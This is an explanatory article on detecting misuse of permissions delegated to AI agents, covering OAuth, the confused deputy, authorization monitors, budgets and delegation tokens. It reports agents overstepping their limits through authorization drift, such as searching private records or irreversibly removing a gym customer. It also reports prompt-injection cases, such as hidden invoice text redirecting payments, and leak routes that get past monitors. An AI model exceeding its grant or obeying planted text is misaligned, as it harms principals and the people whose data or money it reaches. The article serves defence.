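# Detecting misuse of the permissions given to AI agents

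## What delegated permission is and who can misuse it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and reading the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from single prompts and fixed workflows by this loop. An agent needs access to someone's calendar to book a meeting, or to their bank account to pay a bill. Delegated permission is the part of their own access that people and organisations lend to agents for such tasks. Misuse means using this access for purposes outside the agreement under which the agent holds it. The party at fault may be a stranger, an intermediary company or the person who gave the permission, and sometimes nobody intended any harm.

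### How an agent comes to hold authority

The crudest way to give a program access is to give it a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the program has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can't revoke its access without changing the password, which also locks out every other program using it.

OAuth 2.0, the internet standard set out in that document, replaces the password with a token. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. When the printing service asks for access, she signs in and approves the request at a server that the photo site trusts, so the printing service never receives her password. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope (what the holder may reach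 and do) and lifetime. The printing service presents the token with its request, and the photo site checks the token and returns the photos.

Many agents get their access in much the same way. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, builds its sign-in on OAuth. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that the protocol's latest version adds no fundamentally new idea about authorization. One difference is that an agent may keep working across several systems long after the user has left, so it often needs a refresh token, a second credential it can use to get new access tokens as the old ones expire.

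A larger difference is who decides the steps. A printing service runs code that a programmer wrote beforehand, while an agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes. Two ways of reaching the same goal can require quite different access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or disclose them to another company by sending them to a hosted analysis service. Someone who approved the report may never have considered the second option.

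### The parties, and an example

A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent as its accounts assistant. The agent reads suppliers' mail to the accounts department, opens the invoices, pays them up to €2,000 each, and passes queries about orders and deliveries to an agent run by one of the suppliers.

The firm is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It is also the *operator*, because it deploys the assistant and sets its rules. Different parties often hold these two roles. When a traveller books through a travel site's agent, the traveller is the principal and the site is the operator. The software company that supplies the assistant is the *provider*. A *resource owner* owns the data, account or system that the agent reaches, so the firm is the resource owner for its mailbox and bank account, and the supplier is for the order records behind its own agent. An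 *intermediary* is a company that stands between the principal and the final transaction, such as the seller of a shopping agent. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, the provider of the accounts assistant becomes an intermediary if it also handles the payments.

A *permission* is a rule that allows one specific operation or access, such as reading the accounts mailbox. A *grant* is the set of permissions an agent receives for a task, with their conditions. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that represents the owner's approval.) The accounts assistant's grant lets it read mail, open invoices, pay, and write to the supplier's agent. The conditions are the €2,000 ceiling and the purpose of settling what the firm really owes. If the assistant hands part of the work to another agent, the grant it passes on may be narrower than its own but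 never wider. This rule is called attenuation.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between what an agent's tools enable it to do and what its grant permits it to do. This distinction is easy to overlook in practice. For example, an assistant's payment tool may accept any bank account in Europe, but the assistant is only entitled to pay the accounts its grant covers.

### The confused deputy

The difference between what a program can do and what it is allowed to do caused trouble long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

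1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff altered the compiler so that it also collected statistics on language features, in another file in SYSX. To make this possible they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in that directory.
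3. The company's billing records sat in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
4. A user came to know that name and supplied it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence, found it in order and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler had it for an unrelated reason and used it on the user's behalf. A program is a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks an authority tricks it into using its own. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm, but the fault is the same either way.

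Hardy's account of the failed repairs explains why the problem has lasted. The compiler could have refused to write any file outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to edit the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program "switch hats" to state whose authority it was using, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two hats. Hardy also points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence, and that nobody could have seen the problem without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An operator who gives an agent another permission for a new job faces the same difficulty.

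The problem in this story comes from *ambient authority*. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system checks the program's standing rights to decide whether to allow the request. The request does not show which of those rights the program means to use, or for whom. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could not have done so for the billing file because the user held no capability for it.

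The accounts assistant works with ambient authority. It holds one token for the bank and uses it whenever it produces an account number and an amount, whether it was prompted by the finance manager's instruction or by a line in a stranger's invoice. Some connections are even less closely tied to a user's sign-in. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and under its specification, tool programs that communicate over standard input and output, usually on the user's own machine, should take their credentials from their environment.

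Language models make the deputy much easier to confuse, because text alone can do it. In *prompt injection*, somebody plants instructions in material that the model will read as part of its work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him for interview. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which data entered by a stranger runs as a command. Programmers can now prevent it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model can't keep them apart, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. Hardy's capabilities would help only in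 part. They can keep an agent away from files it doesn't need, but an agent whose job is to pay suppliers must be able to make payments, and a planted instruction can cause it to misuse that ability. An agent that pursues an outsider's goal because of planted instructions is a *hijacked agent*.

### Four cases, by who gains

Sorting misuse by technique puts very different problems together. Asking who gains works better for detection, because it points to whose conduct needs checking.

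Sometimes the misuse benefits the principal or someone who gives instructions in the principal's name. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with agencies from four other countries, describes an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere on a company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The insider in this example isn't in the privileged IT group, so the agent is also a confused deputy, but the harm would be the same if the head of IT had made the request to hide something. The misuse takes only an open instruction from someone whose instructions the agent normally follows, with no hidden text or stranger involved. At the invented firm, a manager has the assistant pay her brother's company €9,000,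 split into five invoices of €1,800, for work it never did.

An outsider can gain by steering the agent through planted text or another program that the agent trusts. The same guidance gives a hypothetical example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. One agent can also steer another. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks a permission persuading an agent that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as authorized. At the firm, a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives a "new" bank account for a regular supplier, and the assistant pays €1,950 into that account.

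An intermediary gains when it earns more from some of the agent's choices than from others, for instance through commissions. The agent can then wrong the principal without exceeding any permission, by picking a permitted option that suits the intermediary over one that suits the principal. At the firm, the assistant's provider collects a fee on card payments, and the assistant pays a €1,900 invoice by card although a bank transfer would have cost nothing.

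In the remaining case, nobody set out to gain. The agent goes further than the principal allowed because the extra step looks useful. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, call this *authorization drift*. In their example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has all it needs in the contact record, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. They define the boundary by the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may run. A run counts as drift if even one action crosses that boundary in pursuit of the user's own goal, without an attacker's prompting. At the firm, somebody asks the assistant to clear a backlog of supplier queries, and it pays a disputed invoice of €1,600 because payment closes the query.

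Drift is easy to provoke. Cao and colleagues tested 13 models on 648 tasks built to offer both a sufficient permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The models that completed the most tasks acted without authorisation in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. These figures do not measure how often drift happens in ordinary work, because the team designed the tasks to tempt the models. Human auditors also checked 20 of the tasks and judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent. But for 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the task without unauthorised action, so necessity cannot explain most of the drift.

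Drift is not always easy to distinguish from misuse by the principal. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, a step that the user had not explicitly approved and that the assistant could not reverse. The user benefited, but the incident counts as drift because the user had not asked for that step. Only the user's instructions can show this, since the booking system's records would look the same if the user had asked for it.

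### Why each call looks valid

When the accounts assistant sends a payment request, the bank can check that the token is genuine and has not expired, and that the request falls within the token's scope, but this check does not cover the payment's purpose. All eight of the firm's bad payments (the manager's five and one in each of the other cases) pass because the assistant uses the right token, it may make payments, and each amount is below €2,000.

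Zhou and Zhang describe one way the purpose of a permission gets lost. A user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, the contact at a partner organisation. The written policy records the content and recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting either. The mail service correctly accepts this credential, and a message to Bob goes through. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a calendar assistant that shows the same gap without any faulty translation from policy to credential. The assistant has standing access to calendar, email and internal messages, but the user asks it only to find free meeting slots in the calendar. If it also searches related emails, its permissions still allow each search.

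Tighter credentials would prevent some of this misuse. A payment token limited to known bank accounts would have stopped the fraudster's invoice. It would not have stopped the card fee or the disputed invoice, or payments to the brother's company if the manager had already registered it as a supplier. Some misuse also appears only when several calls are taken together. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The manager's five invoices are similar, because a cap on each payment does not limit the total.

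Records kept afterwards have the same weakness. In the procurement scenario, the Australian Signals Directorate notes that audit logs "appear legitimate" because every action ran under the identity of a trusted agent. Such logs are accurate in that the agent did make the payment, with a valid credential. The evidence that would distinguish the firm's four cases is in the manager's instruction, the text of the invoice that the assistant read just before paying, the contract that gives the provider its card fee, and the wording of the task about supplier queries, none of which appears in the bank's payment log.

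## Set the limits of the permission

The bank let all eight of the firm's bad payments through because it checked them only against the scope of a token. To refuse any of them, a machine needs the assistant's purpose and limits in a form it can compare with each action. Many companies start with something coarser, a role such as "Reader" that carries a fixed bundle of permissions. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a rule that roles can't express: an agent may open a dataset only when it acts for a particular user in a particular workflow. Roles also tend to grow. Microsoft's security guidance on agent identities describes a team that gives an agent a broad Reader role because the job looks read-only. Later the agent also has to fix the problems it finds, and the team grants it more permissions than it needs instead of redesigning the role.

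### A grant that a machine can check

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a grant with seven fields, G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩. The table gives their values for the accounts assistant's grant and for the smaller grant the assistant passes to the supplier's agent when it needs an answer about an order.

| Field | Meaning | Accounts assistant | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
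| h, holder | who may use the grant | accounts assistant | supplier's agent |
| p, purpose | what the work is for | settle-invoices | settle-invoices/query |
| L, labels | kinds of data the holder may carry | invoices, payment details, order queries | order queries |
| O, operations | what the holder may do | read, pay, transmit, delegate | read, transmit |
| S, sinks | where the holder may send data | bank, query thread | query thread |
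| d, depth | how many further times the authority may pass on | 1 | 0 |
| r, revocation bit | whether someone has withdrawn the grant | not withdrawn | not withdrawn |

A sink is any place an agent can send data, such as a mail address, a database or a public comment. The query thread here is a message channel that the assistant and the supplier's agent share. The labels come from connectors, the software that fetches data for the agent. For example, a mail connector marks a message as belonging to a private thread. The agent should not be able to remove that mark by declaring the data harmless.

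The checking falls to a reference monitor, a separate program between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, and the monitor permits it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent proposing the action is the holder of the grant.
2. The purpose of the action is the purpose of the grant or a part of it.
3. The grant includes the operation.
4. The grant includes every label on the data that the action would move.
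5. The grant includes the sink.
6. Nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it in the chain.

Any failed condition causes a refusal. The check only looks things up in sets, so it needs no language model and takes one or two microseconds. Even the purpose is just a name with slashes. "settle-invoices/query" counts as part of "settle-invoices" because it begins with that name and a slash.

Suppose a hidden line in an invoice tells the assistant to email the firm's payment details to a stranger. The assistant may well propose the email, but the monitor, which has not read the invoice, refuses it because the address is not in the sink set. An instruction in the assistant's prompt never to email payment details would give much weaker protection, because a model can ignore text in a prompt and an attacker can override it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes this point about prompt safeguards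 such as "always ask before deleting".

The monitor's guarantee depends on how the fields are filled in. Tran-Truong and colleagues leave this to an "adapter", which turns the user's task into the first grant. Their prototype uses templates, but in a real deployment they would combine the user's confirmation, company policy and a fixed description of each workflow. By default, unlabelled data may not leave the organisation, and a new external sink needs confirmation from the user or a rule from the organisation. The monitor doesn't infer the user's intent, so if the adapter grants too much, the monitor allows the excess.

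### Passing on a smaller grant

The right-hand column of the table follows the attenuation rule, under which a grant may shrink on its way down a chain but never grow. For a parent grant Gₚ and a child grant G꜀, the monitor requires

purpose(G꜀) within purpose(Gₚ), labels(G꜀) ⊆ labels(Gₚ), operations(G꜀) ⊆ operations(Gₚ), sinks(G꜀) ⊆ sinks(Gₚ), and depth(G꜀) < depth(Gₚ).

The symbol ⊆ means everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The parent must also be active and have depth left. The assistant has a depth of 1, so it can pass authority on once, and the supplier's agent, at depth 0, can't pass it on. The rule stops the assistant from handing out a sink it doesn't have, such as a stranger's mail address. But if planted text leads the assistant to add the bank to the supplier's agent's sinks, the formal rule alone would allow it, because the assistant has that sink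 itself. A careful adapter therefore has to keep the assistant's own grant small.

The monitor applies this rule when an agent tries to create the child grant, before the new holder has done anything. Tran-Truong and colleagues regard an over-wide child grant as dangerous even when unused, because it leaves authority outside the chain that the user approved. Checking at creation also lets an auditor trace every permitted action back through a series of shrinking grants to something the user authorized.

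All this holds only for actions that pass through the monitor. The supplier's agent runs on the supplier's machines. The firm's monitor can control what that agent reads from the firm's systems and writes into the query thread, but once the agent has read an order query, the grant doesn't prevent the supplier from copying it elsewhere. The same problem arises within the firm if an agent can open its own network connection, so Tran-Truong and colleagues want to combine the monitor with a block on direct outgoing traffic.

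The prototype's seven fields also include no expiry date, although an operator could add one, and no place for the €2,000 ceiling. The fraudster's invoice for €1,950 passes all six conditions: the assistant is the holder, the purpose is settling an invoice, paying is a granted operation, the data carry granted labels, the bank is a granted sink, and nobody has revoked anything. To catch this payment and the others like it, the firm needs limits on who is asking, on the exact payment and on the running total.

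### What the requester may do

An agent that several people share usually has more access than any one of them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks such an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user who isn't permitted to access it, though the agent is. Checking only the agent's permissions would not reveal the problem.

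The remedy is to allow only what both the user and the agent may do. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) gives the rule as "Effective Permissions = User Departments ∩ Agent Capabilities", where ∩ means the overlap. In its demonstration, Bob may read finance and administration documents. He delegates to a summarising agent that may read finance and engineering documents, so finance is the only department they share. Bob can open three of the five test documents on his own, one of them public, but only two through the agent. If the summariser calls another agent, the policy engine allows only what Bob and every agent in the chain may do.

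Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* already describes the same overlap rule for ordinary applications that act for a signed-in user. An application may have permission to update every profile in an organisation, but that does not let each of its users update everyone else's. Agents make it more tempting to skip the rule and hand over the user's own token. Red Hat calls this impersonation and objects that it gives the agent, and any attacker who takes over the agent, access the agent never needed.

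Permissions are harder to limit when one person asks a question and several people can read the answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent may look up salaries on her behalf, but the other members of the channel aren't allowed to see them. Its answers therefore have to stay within the overlap of what everyone in the channel may see. OAuth was built for one person to delegate part of their own access, and the agent has no standard way to apply the overlap for a whole channel. Finer-grained policies can handle this, but they make the system more complicated.

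At the invented firm, the intersection rule would stop a warehouse worker from using the assistant to see suppliers' bank details or to pay someone. It would not stop the fraudster's invoice, because the fraudster is not a user of the system and the assistant is still working for a finance manager who may make payments. Nor would it stop the manager who pays her brother's company, since she and the assistant are both allowed to make payments. Red Hat's engine also denies any request that has no user behind it, so if the assistant processes invoices as they arrive overnight, the firm would have to name a person on whose standing authority it runs.

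### The exact operation

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator from an operation. The operator is the tool, such as "transfer", and the operation is the tool together with its operands, or concrete values, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An OAuth scope usually names only the operator, so even when a bank receives a specific request, it asks the user only whether the agent may make transfers in general.

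A ceiling, such as the firm's €2,000 limit, is a general policy that holds for every task, while a user's request authorizes one particular payment. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 ceiling does not allow the agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. They want both kinds of limit, and they don't think one can be refined into the other. Permissions for each possible combination of amount and recipient would become too numerous to manage, and some values don't exist yet when the user gives the permission, so nobody can write a fixed scope for a request like "a quarter of my balance".

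The PAuth system uses the wording of the task as the authorization. In its main example, the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs this text, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive it.

1. A language model on Chase's server translates the task into a short program in a restricted language. Nobody runs this program.
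2. Ordinary code extracts from it everything that determines the transfer: the payee, the condition and the formula for the amount. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which ties the number to the query that produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides 1,200 by 4 and compares the result and the payee with the request.

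A request for $301, or for $300 to somebody called John, doesn't match the slice, so Chase asks the user about it. The comparison gives the same result even if an attacker fully controls the agent.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping, together with 634 adversarial calls that changed amounts or recipients, used tools the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls and let all 100 tasks run without asking the user a question, but the team had first reworded the tasks to be complete. In their original wording, 71 tasks went through and the other 29 triggered a question because they left something vague or pointed to a file for the details. The team itself calls the benchmark favourable. Its security argument also assumes that the servers' models translate tasks correctly, that each server is truthful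 about its own data, and that the user reads every task carefully before submitting it.

The 29 tasks resemble the accounts assistant's ordinary work. When the assistant is told to "Pay the invoices that came in today", the amounts and account numbers come from documents written by outsiders. PAuth represents any value that a model has read from a file with a placeholder that no concrete value can match, so a person would be asked about every invoice. The firm could instead word the task so that the amount comes from the purchase order and the account number from the supplier register, and have both systems sign their values. The fraudster's new bank account would then fail to match the account number in the register. Payments to the brother's company would still succeed if the manager had registered the company and written the purchase orders, because a signature proves where a value came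 from, not that the deal was honest.

Checking a call against its task also reduces privacy, because the server has to receive the task. The bank would get the text of the firm's instruction along with the payment.

### A limit on the total

The manager's five invoices of €1,800 got through because each was below the limit on single payments. Rules based on more than a role have the same weakness if they apply to one request at a time. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* argues that attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on the properties of the user, resource, action and circumstances, can't limit what a series of individually permitted accesses adds up to.

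A budget can limit what an agent does over a whole session. Muruaga's scheme sets six ceilings at the start, on the depth of delegation, the accumulated "blast radius" (how much damage the agent's actions could do), irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, combinations of actions across different domains, and computing cost. Infrastructure outside the AI model tracks the totals, and the agent can't renegotiate the budget. In one of his tests, an agent with a budget of two transfers attempts three, and the monitor blocks the third.

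The count has to follow the work down the chain, or an agent could get a fresh budget by delegating. Muruaga therefore makes each agent inherit what the agents above it have already used. For an agent i, the resources still within reach are those in its scope whose damage score is no higher than

βₘₐₓ(i) − βᵤₛₑ꜀(i),

the agent's ceiling minus the budget used so far. He scores resources between 0 and 1 by how many people or systems they affect, how hard the damage is to reverse, and how sensitive the data are. In his illustrations a calendar entry gets 0.14 and a customer's personal record 0.72. Suppose a session starts with a ceiling of 1.0 and the first agent uses 0.4. It then delegates, and the ceiling falls to 0.7, which is Muruaga's conservative default for one step down. The second agent has 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 left, so it can change the calendar entry and can't touch the customer record.

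The ceiling can only fall along the chain and the amount used can only rise, so no agent can reach more than the one above it. Muruaga proves this for a single chain. The proof does not cover agents working side by side, as in the duplicate purchase that Zhou and Zhang describe, where two agents each buy the one item they were allowed. To prevent this, both agents must draw on one shared counter. Zhou and Zhang list shared limits among the things an authorization system must track while a workflow runs.

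His model also limits combinations. An agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send external mail, but not to do both in one session. Muruaga tested this on 544 attacks, taken from a public benchmark, in which an agent tries to steal data. No attack succeeded when the list of forbidden pairs was complete, but 39.9 per cent did when one pair was missing. The protection therefore depends on whoever writes the list anticipating every dangerous pair. It also does little to prevent harm that takes just one permitted action. Of the benchmark's 510 attacks of that sort, 60.4 per cent still succeeded with the complete list.

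A useful budget for the firm would count euros. If the assistant may pay any one supplier at most €5,000 a month, the monitor refuses the brother's third invoice, which would raise the total from €3,600 to €5,400. The firm loses €3,600 instead of €9,000. The period matters as much as the sum here. Muruaga's counters reset with each session, and he reports that an attack gets through if it reads data in one session and sends it in another. A manager could get around a daily budget in the same way by submitting one invoice a day. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unresolved gaps in the field, enforcement at the moment an agent calls a tool and limits on accumulated access.

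### How the limits held up in tests

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates what a model tries to do from what its permissions let it do, by recording each request once and replaying it unchanged under broad and narrow permissions. Hagverdiyev ran five small models through 128 scenarios with files, calendars, mail and payments, in which the retrieved content contained planted instructions. Under a broad token, between 8.9 and 37.8 per cent of the models' valid decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. Under three versions of a token restricted to the task, none did, although the models had been hijacked just as often, since the requests were the same. However, Hagverdiyev wrote the correct scope for each task by hand, so the result shows what well-chosen permissions can achieve but not how to choose them.

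Tran-Truong and colleagues based their tests on five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and updating customer records. In a basic run, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. They treat this as a check that the program follows its own rules, because each attack asked for something the grant plainly excluded. The two models in this part of the study, with three and seven billion parameters, followed the planted instruction in 44 and 42 of the 45 cases, respectively.

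A more demanding test used 26 attacks designed with knowledge of how the monitor works. In some, the agent asked for forbidden sinks or wider grants, but in most it stayed within the authority it already had. It might declare that secret data had no label, write a secret to shared memory for a second agent to forward, or put a secret into a message it was allowed to send. The team ran the attacks, along with five legitimate tasks as controls, under five treatments. It counted a leak only if the secret reached a place where the attacker could see it.

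| Treatment | What it checks | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | nothing | 18 | 0 |
| Static allowlist | whether the sink is on a fixed list | 3 | 0 |
| Label-flow control | whether data with this label may go to this sink | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | whether the message contains the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | all six conditions of the grant | 3 | 0 |

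On these figures DelegateGuard is no better than a plain list of allowed sinks. It did better in ten further cases, stopping all ten while the allowlist let them all through. In five, a leftover agent tried to carry on after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed sink. Label-flow control doesn't record who holds the authority, whether a child grant is narrower than its parent, or whether someone has revoked a grant higher up. A richer version could still complement DelegateGuard by setting rules for releasing data to particular readers.

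These results are encouraging, but the workflows are largely templates with a single legitimate sink each. The email workflow also ran over 517,401 real messages from Enron, but the monitor checks only labels, not the text, so this tested its capacity rather than the accuracy of its decisions. The main experiments used small models. A supporting check with models of up to 72 billion parameters found leaks through the same public sink in 11 to 20 per cent of cases. Using a stronger model shouldn't affect the monitor much, because the monitor ignores the model's reasoning, but a stronger model might be better at finding uses for permitted actions that nobody had considered.

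### Mistakes in the grant

The monitor in these tests enforced grants that the team had written correctly. Tran-Truong and colleagues then kept the monitor fixed and varied the adapter's output over eleven configurations, replaying the 45 attacks and 45 legitimate actions each time. With the minimal grant, no attack succeeded. When the grant included one extra sink, an external web address of the kind people add for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on a grant that the user had revoked.

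Three other configurations let no attacks through and blocked all 45 legitimate actions. One had the wrong label, one lacked permission to transmit, and one had too broad a purpose. The last result is odd because a broader purpose should allow more actions under the rule as written. It probably reflects the prototype's simple matching of purpose names. Extra labels, an unused operation or additional depth made no difference in these tests.

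An operator would learn of a missing permission to transmit on the first day, because nothing works and somebody complains. The convenience sink blocked no legitimate actions, so users would have had no reason to report it. Complaints therefore push operators toward looser limits. Microsoft warns of teams that grant an agent a broad Owner or Admin role to get a pilot project moving and never reduce it. A limit that blocks real work may therefore end up less safe than a slightly looser one that people leave in place.

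Even well-made limits block some legitimate work. Muruaga measured how often an agent completed its user's task in 949 benchmark runs that also contained an attack. The completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when every condition was strictly enforced, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve the riskier actions. The loss under strict enforcement was largest in banking, where completion fell from 68.8 to 50.0 per cent. Approvals raised it to 58.8 per cent. At the invented firm, the €5,000 monthly budget that catches the brother's third invoice would also block a supplier who has delivered everything on time and bills €6,000 in a month. A rule that accepts only registered accounts would delay payment to a supplier who really has changed banks. Somebody has to be available to approve these exceptions, or the assistant's users will ask for wider permissions.

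### The leak that a grant can't stop

All three attacks that got past DelegateGuard came from the code-review workflow. The agent was reviewing a vulnerability that was still secret, and it was allowed to comment on a public repository, so it could post the secret in a comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this is a general limit (Proposition 1).

A monitor might decide on each action using only the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, ignoring the message's content and size. Such a monitor can permit arbitrary secret content to leave through any sink that an active grant authorizes and outsiders can read.

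The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits. Such a message exists because the grant authorizes the sink. A second message can contain a secret but have the same holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain. The monitor checks only those attributes, so it permits the second message too, and anyone who can read the sink gets the secret.

Changing the labels when the content changes narrows the gap where the labels are accurate. If the assistant copies a rival supplier's prices into the query thread, the connector's label for those prices should stay attached to them, and the monitor should refuse. But a language model composes its messages from everything it has read, and somebody has to decide which labels a paraphrase of three documents should carry. The prototype assumes that labels survive such transformations, and for the 26 attacks the team let the untrusted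 agent declare its own labels. Accurate labels also don't protect a secret of the same kind as the permitted data. For example, the label that lets the assistant discuss one late delivery with the supplier would also cover a complete list of the firm's open orders.

How much leaks depends on how many sinks outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 84 attacks on three more workflows with such sinks, and 36 succeeded. When they treated every legitimate sink as internal, none succeeded. So an operator can remove part of the problem by making sinks private. But the accounts assistant needs its public sinks. The supplier reads the query thread, and every payee reads the reference line on a bank transfer. Planted text could make the assistant write another supplier's account number in that line.

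A content filter would catch some of this, but the output monitor in the tests, which relied on such a filter alone, blocked four of the five legitimate tasks as well as every leak. Those tasks also involved sending confidential data, but to people who were supposed to have it. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using the grant to decide whether an agent may use a sink at all, and adding content checks only at the sinks that outsiders can read. At the firm, this means monitoring what the assistant writes in the query thread and the payment references, and how much, because the grant permits both harmless and harmful messages.

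## Record who acted for whom

The firm's monitor refuses payments outside the assistant's grant, but when a payment inside the grant turns out to be wrong, the firm needs records to work out who caused it. If the finance manager gave the assistant her own bank login, the bank's log lists the fraudster's €1,950 payment as hers. Nobody can tell from that entry whether she made the payment herself, told the assistant to make it, or knew nothing about it because a planted instruction had steered the assistant. The manager who paid her brother's company can also use this ambiguity to blame the assistant.

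*Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this kind of credential sharing as already common. Such sharing undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that nobody can later deny having made a transaction. Running an agent on a laptop under the user's own account has the same effect. Giving the agent its own key is better, but anyone who obtains a static key or an ordinary access token can use it, and people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST therefore favours short-lived tokens and methods that make the sender prove it holds a matching secret.

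### A credential with two names

Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that an agent should have its own identity and act only under a delegation from a user. The credential then has to name both the agent and the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, provides a way to do this with the "actor claim", a field in the token that identifies whoever is acting for the user.

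1. The assistant sends the authorization server two tokens, one that represents the finance manager and one that represents itself.
2. The server checks both. The manager's token may include a further field, "may_act", that names who is entitled to act for her.
3. The server issues a new token. Its "sub" (subject) field names the finance manager, and its "act" (actor) field names the assistant.
4. The bank checks the new token and can write both names in its log.

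If the assistant sends only the manager's token, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token, so the bank can't distinguish the assistant from the manager.

The actor claim can also hold a chain of agents. When the supplier's agent takes over a query and calls the supplier's warehouse system, the new token names the supplier's agent as the current actor and nests the accounts assistant inside as the previous one. Jones and colleagues intend the nested names as history. The warehouse system must base its decision on only the subject and the current actor, so a rule like Red Hat's, which counts every agent in the chain, can't use the nested names in that decision.

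An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the manager's token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. The firm therefore needs its own record of which grant came from which. This gets harder when an agent has several grants from different people. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that can revoke one grant while a shared agent keeps its access through any other valid chain of grants, provided the system knows all the chains.

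With an actor claim, the authorization server attests to the delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user sign it, in a design with three tokens. The first identifies the user and is the same as in an ordinary web login. The second identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limitations. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. A service that receives the tokens can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular user, and that this user granted the permissions. The delegation token can also include an address where the service should log the agent's actions. With this design, the finance manager at the firm could no longer deny having authorized the assistant to pay suppliers, but her signature would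 not show that she wanted any particular payment.

### The state of the standards

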